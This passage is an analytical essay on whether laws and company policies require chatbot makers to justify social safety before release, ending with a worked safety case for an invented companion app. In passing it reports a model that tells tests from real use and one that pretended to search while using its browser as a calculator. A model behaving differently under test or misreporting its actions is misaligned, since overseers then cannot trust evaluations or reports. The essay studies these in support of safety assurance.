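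But stating who chose a threshold doesn't give them the right to choose it. OpenAI admits that its largely automated process for turning public input into rules may not provide enough legitimacy. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* answers a similar worry about a global constitution for AI by noting that constitutions now regarded as legitimate at first excluded many people. Those people and their descendants could later fight for the vote and change the rules, but users of the companion service can only complain or leave unless someone outside the company can overrule its board.

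## Does any law or company policy require a case for social safety?

None of the main laws in Britain, the European Union or the United States gives a regulator the power to stop the launch of a chatbot, such as a companion app, because of its effects on minds, relationships or institutions. Such a regulator could overrule the company's board, as HSE can overrule the operator of an oil platform. Several laws do make developers assess some of these effects, and one European code has them explain in writing why certain risks are acceptable. But as of December 2026, developers almost always decide for themselves whether to release a chatbot.

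### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 counts psychological as well as physical harm, but it applies to only three kinds of service. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* lists these as services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services featuring pornography. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act covers sites where users build chatbot characters and share them with other users, as well as chatbots that search the web. But an app in which one person talks privately to a character the company made may fall outside all three groups.

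A company whose service falls under the Act must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess legal content that could harm them, such as material promoting suicide or eating disorders. For adult users, the duties are mostly limited to illegal content, so a company does not have to assess whether lawful, agreeable replies are deepening an adult's delusion.

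Ofcom does not approve services before launch, but it can demand the risk assessment, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block the service. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for withholding information, including its risk assessment. A month later it fined a company £50,000 for lacking proper age checks on its "nudify" site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs. Neither of these early cases required Ofcom to decide whether an argument about psychological harm was good enough.

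Parliament has started to close the gap for private chatbots. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content. They may use this power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for certain serious offences, and they may not change the definition of harm. Because encouraging suicide is a crime, the new duties could cover a chatbot that encouraged a user to kill himself, but not one that made a user feel guilty about going out with friends. Ministers have until 31 December 2026 to lay draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress.

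The same Act could produce better evidence about children's deaths. Under a provision that is mostly not yet in force, coroners will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of many deaths of children aged 5 to 17. Ofcom can then order companies to keep information about the child's use of their services. If that information includes chat logs, the order could stop a company from deleting them before an inquest can examine what a chatbot told the child.

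Some parliamentarians want a broader law. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain. Such a body could set requirements for both the companion app's makers and the developer of the model they use.

### Testing chatbots like goods

In November 2026 a group of British MPs and peers called for chatbots to be safety-tested like goods. Existing product law does not cover all chatbots, because the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item. That definition includes a plush cat with a chatbot inside it, but not the same chatbot on a phone.

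Safety rules for goods also require less than the comparison suggests. Makers assess most goods themselves and keep the records, and government inspectors do not test them before sale. British toy makers have to analyse chemical, mechanical, electrical and fire hazards, among others, but the list does not include psychological hazards. A talking toy cat could therefore pass every test on the list and still describe massacres to a three-year-old.

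A regulation the European Union adopted in 2025 will require makers of digital toys to consider children's mental health in the safety assessment they complete before sale. This is one of the clearest legal requirements to assess a social harm before release, but it covers only toys and does not apply until August 2030.

A separate European directive on product liability treats software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a toy. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for medically recognised damage to their psychological health, so loneliness alone would not qualify. The directive gives developers a good reason to collect evidence of safety, but a court will examine that evidence only after somebody has been harmed.

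### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, sets out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
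4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Papers that quote the Commission's 2021 proposal describe a much narrower ban, which covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended distortion. The last change matters for the companion app because its developers never decided to keep anyone at home.

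Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes manipulative techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist", so a company could not defend itself simply by pointing out that its user knew she was talking to software.

The ban would still be difficult to apply to her case. One cancelled dinner is not significant harm. A lost friendship might be, but a regulator would have to show that the app used a manipulative technique and that this technique, rather than a quarrel or a new job, was likely to end the friendship. A companion that was simply good company would probably not meet the second condition.

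The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There appears to be no published decision against a chatbot under the ban. It does not require developers to show in advance that a system is not manipulative. Another ban, on AI nudification tools, took effect in the first week of December 2026.

The Act sets stricter rules for the biased hiring tool. Recruitment software is on the Act's list of high-risk systems, though companion apps are not. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights, check their data for bias and document the results before sale. In most cases they assess their own compliance. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The new date for hiring tools is 2 December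 2027.

### A written justification before release

The closest thing to a required safety case is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act requires their developers to assess and reduce these risks, and following the code is a voluntary way to show that they have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still comply with the Act.

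Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report containing "a detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are much like the defeaters in an assurance case. The signatory must also include its test results, with at least five randomly chosen input-output examples from each relevant test. Independent evaluators normally test the model too, unless the signatory can't find qualified ones or shows that the model is no riskier than one already on the market.

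The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It describes manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers a model that helps a political group mislead an electorate, but not one that reinforces a single user's delusion.

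Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include public mental health, discrimination and democratic processes, so a developer has to consider all the kinds of harm in the four cases except, perhaps, lost friendships. But it doesn't have to justify every risk it considers. The code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model doesn't need such capabilities to flatter a deluded man, so a developer could reasonably read the code as leaving that harm out, even if its model did it to thousands of people.

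The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. For manipulation, it must define measurable risk levels based on what its model can do, add a safety margin, and explain why staying below a given level is acceptable. It may go ahead only if its own assessment finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the justification but does not have to approve it.

The Commission does have powers over a model once it is on the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict access to a model or recall it. Before stopping a product this way, the Commission would have to establish that the harm counted as systemic.

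### Does ChatGPT fall under the Digital Services Act?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers more social harms than any of the other laws discussed here. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Their owners must assess risks to children, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit.

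On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so nobody can yet judge how well the rules work for a chatbot.

The designation is for a search engine, and it is unsettled how far it covers ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and that much of its use involves no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT answers a search about an election but not how it comforts a suicidal user.

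The rules should give outsiders more evidence in either case. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and check whether OpenAI's remedies are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which is using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

The Grok scandal shows that a company can leave a hazard out of its own risk assessment. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress real people in photographs, including children. The chatbot produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X had been subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act since 2023, but none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed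 the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

The Commission is still investigating. Its €120 million fine against X was for breaking transparency rules (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*), and X is contesting it with the American government's support. Vergnolle points out that regulators who cannot act effectively against sexual images of children, which are plainly illegal, are unlikely to do better with addictive design or disinformation.

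The Commission has begun to question companies' assessments of psychological harm. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling and autoplay could harm users' well-being. If it confirms that view, it will have rejected a company's assessment of a slow, diffuse harm. The Commission could make a similar decision about a companion app only if the app reached about 45 million Europeans a month.

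### California and the federal regulator

No US federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. California's SB 243, the best-known state law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators must publish the protocol, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that child.

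From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to crisis services, but they need not report what happened to those users. SB 243 does not cover delusions or displaced friendships, and it does not require anyone to review the protocol before launch. People harmed by an operator's violation of the law can sue for damages and for a court order requiring the operator to comply.

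The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand evidence even where no law requires a company to prepare it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

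The FTC can use these demands to find out what a company knew, but it has set no standard for how safe a chatbot should be. It can act against deceptive claims, so it has more grounds to act when a company has promised safety than when it has promised nothing. It can also act against an unfair practice, meaning one that causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which the benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but a clear risk to health can.

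### A duty of care

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress give chatbot companies a duty of care towards children. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, test their products for such harm and publish the results. The paper cites ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media, a children's charity, rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. In conversations about suicide, eating disorders and losing touch with reality, the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers to a hotline or a professional.

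Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch this before release. That is plausible, but OpenAI already had some warning, because it had acknowledged weaknesses in how ChatGPT handled distress. A duty might have helped more by stopping the company from releasing the product until it had dealt with those weaknesses.

The proposal would be weaker against harms that are harder to foresee. A court could easily find that a company should have anticipated a suicidal teenager, since researchers and lawsuits have documented such cases for years. It might not find that the company should have anticipated a friendship fading over 18 months. The duty also would not protect adults.

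Lawsuits already provide some accountability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. The threat of damages may do little to restrain a small company that can go bankrupt while its technology stays in use, which strengthens the case for testing before release.

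### The inability argument

Leading AI developers have also set rules for themselves, and some have promised to write safety cases. For today's models, the usual argument is that the model cannot do the harm in question. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* took this view in 2024, when it judged that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, and so tests of their capabilities were enough. The "inability argument" has three steps:

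1. To cause a particular harm, such as a biological attack, a model would need a particular capability, such as guiding a novice through the hardest laboratory steps.
2. Testers tried hard to bring out that capability and found that the model lacked it.
3. The model therefore cannot cause the harm in that way.

If the first two steps are sound, the developer does not need to know who will use the model or what for, which makes the argument attractive for a general-purpose model. The argument becomes harder to sustain as models improve, and the Institute expected developers to need other arguments for more capable models.

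For most social harms, the inability argument fails at the second step. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion if it can hold a conversation and agree with what a user says, and any useful chatbot can do both. Every product that Liao and colleagues tested gave some harmful replies to simulated suicidal users.

Developers can instead argue that their safeguards will stop the model from doing harm, or that the model is trained well enough not to do it. Both arguments depend on a failure rate. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If its safeguards worked for 99.9% of them, they would still fail this many people:

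1,200,000 × 0.001 = 1,200 a week

The developer would then have to say why 1,200 is acceptable, which the inability argument lets it avoid.

The inability argument works somewhat better for political persuasion, because researchers can compare a model with other ways of changing minds. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study in which some participants had no AI help and others talked to a model with explicit or less explicit instructions to steer them. If a model persuaded people no better than the alternative, its developer could argue that it added little to the risk. But current models can shift opinions by several points in a single conversation, and a campaign might choose a model that is no more persuasive than a human canvasser because it costs far less.

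### Which social harms do company policies cover?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly covers one social harm, manipulation. It now includes an "exploratory" capability level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind ran the related tests on Gemini 3 Pro. The level concerns misuse, so it might not cover an AI companion that manipulates its user without being told to.

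By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving political misuse to its usage policies and other rules. The remaining categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also focused on catastrophic risks, such as weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

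Developers do test for other social harms outside these frameworks. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Checking every new model for these harms is an improvement, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a level of emotional reliance at which it would not release a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the law concerns only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Slight harm to the mental health of millions of chatbot users would not meet that definition. Companies can drop voluntary commitments more easily than legal requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation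 cites an assessment that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

### The safety engineers' criticism

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues argued that safety cases for frontier AI adopt little of the substance of the engineering method they are named after. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their long use in nuclear power and aviation. But that record supports their use for AI only if developers also adopt the practices behind it, such as keeping a hazard log and making design decisions that reduce risk from the start.

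Feakins and colleagues also criticise the choice of harms. One influential proposal defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when it reaches that threshold, and who decides. They note that such definitions omit psychological harm from sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users too readily.

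Feakins and colleagues give worked examples that show how reducing one risk can increase another. To stop a model from helping with weapons, a developer might train it on people's ratings of its answers. That training can make the model more sycophantic, because people tend to like agreement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the person responsible may then choose to accept the extra sycophancy. In a safety case limited to weapons, this would count as progress, even though users of a companion app built on the model would bear the new risk.

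The criticism is persuasive about method, but it does not provide a safety case for social harm. The example diagram from Feakins and colleagues has the top claim "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and covers two dangers, weapons and a model that hides its real goals. They acknowledge that AI also lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive detailed safety requirements. A developer that followed their advice throughout a model's life would still have to set its own requirements for the model's conversations with a lonely user.

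### The duties compared

| Duty | Social harms covered | Evidence required | Reviewer | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Psychological harm from illegal content, and from content harmful to children | Written risk assessment | Ofcom, after launch | None in advance; a court can block the service later |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Significant harm from manipulation or from exploiting vulnerable people | None in advance | National regulators | No approval stage; regulators can order a banned system off the market |
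| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (December 2027 for hiring tools) | Discrimination and other harm to fundamental rights | Risk management records and technical documents | Usually the maker, then national regulators | No regulator's approval for most systems; regulators can order withdrawal |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Large-scale manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer identifies | Written justification, test results and usually outside evaluation | The EU's AI Office | The developer decides; the Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
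| EU Digital Services Act (January 2027 for ChatGPT) | Harm to children, mental well-being, rights and elections | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit | Auditors and the Commission | None in advance; fines and orders later |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm; children's exposure to sexual material | Published protocol; yearly referral figures from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention; courts if somebody sues | No approval stage, but an operator without a protocol may not run the chatbot |
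| US consumer protection law | Substantial injury from unfair or deceptive practices | Whatever the FTC demands | FTC and the courts | None in advance; orders after an investigation |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm from misuse of a model to manipulate people | Capability tests | The company | The company decides |
| OpenAI's standard tests | Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | Test results | The company | The company decides |

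## What would a full assurance method contain?

None of these laws or policies requires the maker of a companion chatbot to argue, before release, that the product is socially safe. A maker who wanted to argue this would need eight components: a bounded claim, a baseline, a hazard log, a threshold, an argument for each hazard, evidence to match each claim, a record of defeaters, and monitoring that can reopen the case. This section uses the example of Wren, an invented companion chatbot that two million adults talk to every week. Its maker, also invented, wants to replace version 4.1 with version 4.2.

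### A claim small enough to check

The claim that Wren is safe can't be tested because it doesn't specify the harms, users or dates it covers. The company could instead claim that, from March to May 2027, version 4.2 will not create an unacceptable risk of three harms among adults in Britain who use it by text. The harms are suicide or self-harm after Wren mishandles a crisis, a delusion that Wren reinforces, and the loss of close relationships through dependence on Wren. For the third harm, the claim also covers users' friends and relatives.

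The time limit comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which presents a draft safety case for an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI model. The safety claim is valid for three months, and the company has to check it again whenever the model changes.

A narrow claim is easier to test, but it also lets a company leave out whatever would embarrass it. Wren's makers should therefore list what they have excluded, such as children who lie about their age, breaches of privacy and political persuasion, and name who is dealing with each. Experience in aviation suggests that omissions matter more than faulty checks. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check its systems properly against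 their safety requirements. The fault lay in the requirements, which had missed a hazard or dealt with it badly.

### What to compare Wren with

Version 4.1 is the easiest baseline but a poor one, because if 4.1 has been causing people to lose friends, 4.2 could match it and do just as much damage. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in AI safety cases generally, where developers often argue that a system is no worse than an existing one that nobody certified.

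A waiting list would give a better comparison. The company could pick some new applicants at random, ask them to wait three months, and survey them alongside those who start at once. The company would lose some subscriptions. Some of the people waiting would also sign up with a rival, and this would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any effect.

Some hazards don't need a baseline. For crises, the company can simply count failures. If Wren encourages a suicidal user to go ahead, it doesn't matter that a stranger on an internet forum might have done the same.

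### Hazards, controls and thresholds

To fill its hazard log, the company could use the guide words and control maps described earlier, then compare the result with known cases. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sorted the 51,693 harmful replies in their simulations into 15 patterns of failure, which would make a useful checklist. Four entries in Wren's log might read:

| Hazard | Main control | Threshold | Owner |
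|---|---|---|---|
| Wren mishandles a suicidal crisis | A separate detector hands the conversation to a script written by clinicians | Each week, a critical failure for at most 1 in 1,000 users in crisis | Clinical director |
| Wren agrees with a delusion | Training, and tests on long conversations | Each week, a critical failure for at most 1 in 1,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania | Clinical director |
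| Wren displaces close relationships | Developers may not choose between versions by hours of use | At three months, average loneliness no more than 0.05 standard deviations above the waiting list; nothing agreed for longer use | Head of product |
| The supplier changes the underlying language model | A contract that fixes the version | No change without notice | Head of engineering |

The crisis detector is what engineers call a guard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define assurance as having good reasons to believe that a system will do certain harmful things no more often than a stated rate. They doubt that anyone can give such reasons for a learned model alone, because its workings are too opaque, so they prefer to surround it with simpler systems that catch its mistakes. This works only partly for Wren, because a detector that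 can recognise despair in ordinary language is probably a learned model too, and may miss the same hints that Wren misses. Dependence is even harder to guard against, because there is no single message for a detector to block.

The log should also give a reason for each threshold. Barrett and Bloomfield's group set a target of 1 in 10,000 in their example and recorded as an open problem that nobody had derived it. Suppose Wren's board chose 1 in 1,000 after a panel of psychiatrists, crisis workers and people who had survived a suicide attempt asked for 1 in 10,000. The board might reasonably reply that a detector sensitive enough to meet the panel's figure would also interrupt 60,000 people a week who were not in crisis. Readers could then debate whether those interruptions matter more than the extra failures. The cost of testing would not justify the board's choice, since simulated conversations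 are cheap.

### The case in outline

With these pieces in place, the company can set out its argument hazard by hazard:

- Top claim: from March to May 2027, Wren 4.2 creates no unacceptable risk of the three named harms.
  - Crisis: each week, at most 1 in 1,000 users in crisis experiences a critical failure.
    - The definition of "critical failure" covers the replies that clinicians consider dangerous. Evidence: review by clinicians and former patients.
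    - Wren fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated crises. Evidence: 3,000 simulated conversations.
    - Simulated crises predict real ones. Evidence: incomplete.
    - About 3,000 users are in crisis each week. Evidence: OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, until Wren has its own.
  - Delusion: each week, at most 1 in 1,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania experiences a critical failure.
    - The company supports this with the same four kinds of claim, using longer conversations.
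  - Dependence: Wren does not cost its users close relationships.
    - Wren does not discourage users from leaving or from seeing friends. Evidence: scripted tests.
    - After three months, users are no lonelier than people on the waiting list, within the threshold. Evidence: a planned trial.
    - Users keep their close relationships after a year or more. Evidence: none.
  - Completeness: the log includes every serious way in which Wren could cause the three harms. Evidence: two independent hazard analyses and incident reports.
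  - Change: the claims above remain true after any update. Evidence: repeated tests and version records.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in such an argument to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be too. This helps to expose missing claims. For example, Wren could pass all 3,000 simulated crises and still fail people in real ones, so the crisis branch needs an explicit claim that the simulation results predict what happens to real people.

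### Three thousand people a week

If Wren's users show explicit signs of suicidal intent as often as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's, at 0.15% a week, the number in crisis each week is

2,000,000 × 0.0015 = 3,000

Suppose the company runs 3,000 simulated crises and finds no critical failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

and 0.1% of 3,000 people is three failures a week, or 39 over the three months. Wren would just meet its threshold, but only if the simulated conversations represent real ones.

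A clean run would also be surprising, because the best product that Liao and colleagues tested received at least one harmful flag in almost half of its conversations. Wren's makers could get a clean run more easily by defining failure narrowly. If they counted only active encouragement, they would pass a chatbot that responded kindly but never mentioned a helpline. Liao and colleagues found something close to this in companion apps, which scored 5.4% for referring users to crisis help, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots.

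Experts don't fully agree on a wider definition either. Two of the six experts who reviewed Liao and colleagues' definitions rejected the one for "substituting professional care". OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ChatGPT's replies about mental health. The company should therefore publish its definition, with examples of replies its reviewers disagreed on.

The bound also depends on the quality of the test. If the software that judges the conversations catches only 80% of failures, a clean run of 3,000 is worth only 2,400, and the bound rises to 0.125%, or nearly four people a week. Repetition can weaken the result much more. Suppose the company wrote 60 simulated characters and ran each one 50 times. If Wren always treats the same character in the same way, it has really passed 60 tests:

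3 ÷ 60 = 5%

That would allow 150 failures a week. The true number is probably between three and 150, so the company should create many more characters before it runs more conversations with each.

### Do simulated crises predict real ones?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a "measured" claim from a "useful" one. Wren's measured claim is that a judge found no critical failure in 3,000 simulated conversations. The useful claim is about what happens to real people, and the company needs a reason to think the first claim supports the second.

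Its critics could attack that move with two kinds of defeater, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a run of real conversations in which Wren talked users out of phoning a helpline. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false. In this case, the reason would be that simulated users don't talk like people in crisis.

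Good evidence supports this doubt, although most of it comes from other kinds of conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played users. The models gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested chatbots with members of the public. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and simulated conversations failed to predict the problems this caused. Wren may have similar problems when a suicidal person hides how bad things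 are.

Wren may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

The same paper offers the most promising way to remove the defeater. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then wrote the next reply. The researchers graded these replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, and later compared the forecast with what happened. Wren's makers could do the same with conversations in which users of version 4.1 showed signs of crisis.

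Most of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the researchers attribute the error to differences between the test set-up and the live product. If Wren's real failure rate were five times its bound, the three failures a week would become 15, and at 21 times the bound they would become 63.

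The company could allow for a fivefold error by testing more. If it replayed 15,000 crises with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.02%, or 0.1% after multiplying by five. But OpenAI measured its errors on ChatGPT, so the company would have to measure its own. It could treat the defeater as answered once its forecasts had stayed within a factor of five for several releases in a row and clinicians had checked the live count.

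Replay has other gaps. It tests one reply at a time, while some crises build up over weeks, and it misses users who refuse to share their conversations. A new company has no conversations to replay, and public collections are a weaker substitute. When Williams and colleagues used one, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That collection also probably contains few conversations like those of a user who spends a night confiding in an AI companion.

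### How sure is the company?

A safety case has to establish how safe the system is and how confident anyone should be in that conclusion. For Wren's crisis branch, the claim is at most three failures a week. The 95% in the 3/*n* rule measures confidence in only one step of the argument.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how quickly doubts add up. They examined part of a case about cyberattacks in which seven components all had to be true. To be 95% sure of the whole, they needed to be 99.3% sure of each component, because

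0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Wren's crisis branch rests on four claims. If the company were 95% sure of each and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 81% sure of all four. Such percentages are partly guesswork for claims about things like how realistic a simulation is. Barrett and Fox's group found it hard to assign numbers, but trying helped them improve the argument. They also suggest that separate lines of evidence for the same claim might raise confidence in it. For Wren, these could be replayed conversations and clinicians' checks.

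A company can avoid percentages by keeping a register of defeaters. Part of Wren's might look like this:

| Defeater | What would remove it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users don't talk like people in crisis | Replay forecasts close to live rates for several releases | Open, serious |
| The judge misses failures | Clinicians reread a random sample and find few | Partly answered |
| Wren's users are in crisis more often than ChatGPT's | A count from Wren's own conversations | Open, quick to settle |
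| Dependence appears only after a year | A comparison that lasts more than a year | Open, with no answer due by May |

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to measure confidence by the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found. This measure is easy to inflate, because Wren's makers could think of 40 trivial doubts, answer them all and report 40 out of 44 resolved, even if the other four were serious. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number, which is harder to manipulate but requires someone to judge severity.

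The company also has to choose where to start. Barrett and Fox's group would rank defeaters by how much each one damages the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. By that ranking, Wren's makers should count users in crisis first, because the count takes little work and could change the rest of the argument. If 0.5% of Wren's lonelier users were in crisis, there would be 10,000 of them each week, and the same failure rate would mean ten failures instead of three.

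### Where the evidence on dependence runs out

The first steps of the dependence branch are practical. Testers can script hundreds of goodbyes and check that Wren lets people end the conversation. The waiting-list trial can then measure loneliness and time spent with friends after three months. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people in each group, which is feasible for a product with two million users.

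No evidence supports the next claim, which is about a year or more of use. Published trials of companion chatbots have lasted about a month, and few applicants would wait a year for Wren. Liao and colleagues leave to future work the dependence that builds up over longer conversations. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) and *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which examines how chatbots and users can reinforce each other's beliefs, both call for research on effects that accumulate with use.

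The company could not fill the gap with other available evidence, such as high satisfaction scores, a psychologist's approval of the design, or the three-month result with the dates left off, because none of it measures whether people still see their friends after a year.

A truthful company could make the narrower claim that, after three months, Wren's users were on average no lonelier than people on the waiting list, within 0.05 standard deviations. That would be worth knowing, but an average can hide a few users who have withdrawn from everyone, so the company should also report how many people in each group became much lonelier.

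It could also limit the release. If Wren eventually causes 1% of its users to lose a close friendship, a release to 50,000 people would harm 500 of them before anyone found out, compared with 20,000 at full scale. This option is much better for a new product, because Wren already has two million users, and keeping most of them on version 4.1 would protect them only from whatever is new in 4.2.

The remaining option is to leave the doubt open and say so. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a finished case to contain unresolved defeaters if somebody accepts them as residual risks. A board can sensibly accept a risk when it knows roughly how large it is. Here nobody knows whether 1 user in 10,000 or 1 in 10 would lose a friendship through long use, so the board would be accepting a risk of unknown size on behalf of users and their friends. It could not honestly keep the top claim as first written. The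 revised claim would cover crises, delusions and the first three months of dependence, followed by a sentence such as "We do not know whether using Wren for a year or more damages close relationships." The company should show that sentence to users before they sign up.

### When the case reopens

Wren's safety case starts to go out of date on the day of release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a case after deployment among the questions that need research. The simplest answer is to agree in advance which events will reopen the case. For Wren, these could include a change to the model, a doubling of the share of users in crisis, a death that follows a conversation with Wren, a worrying result from the waiting-list trial, and the end of May.

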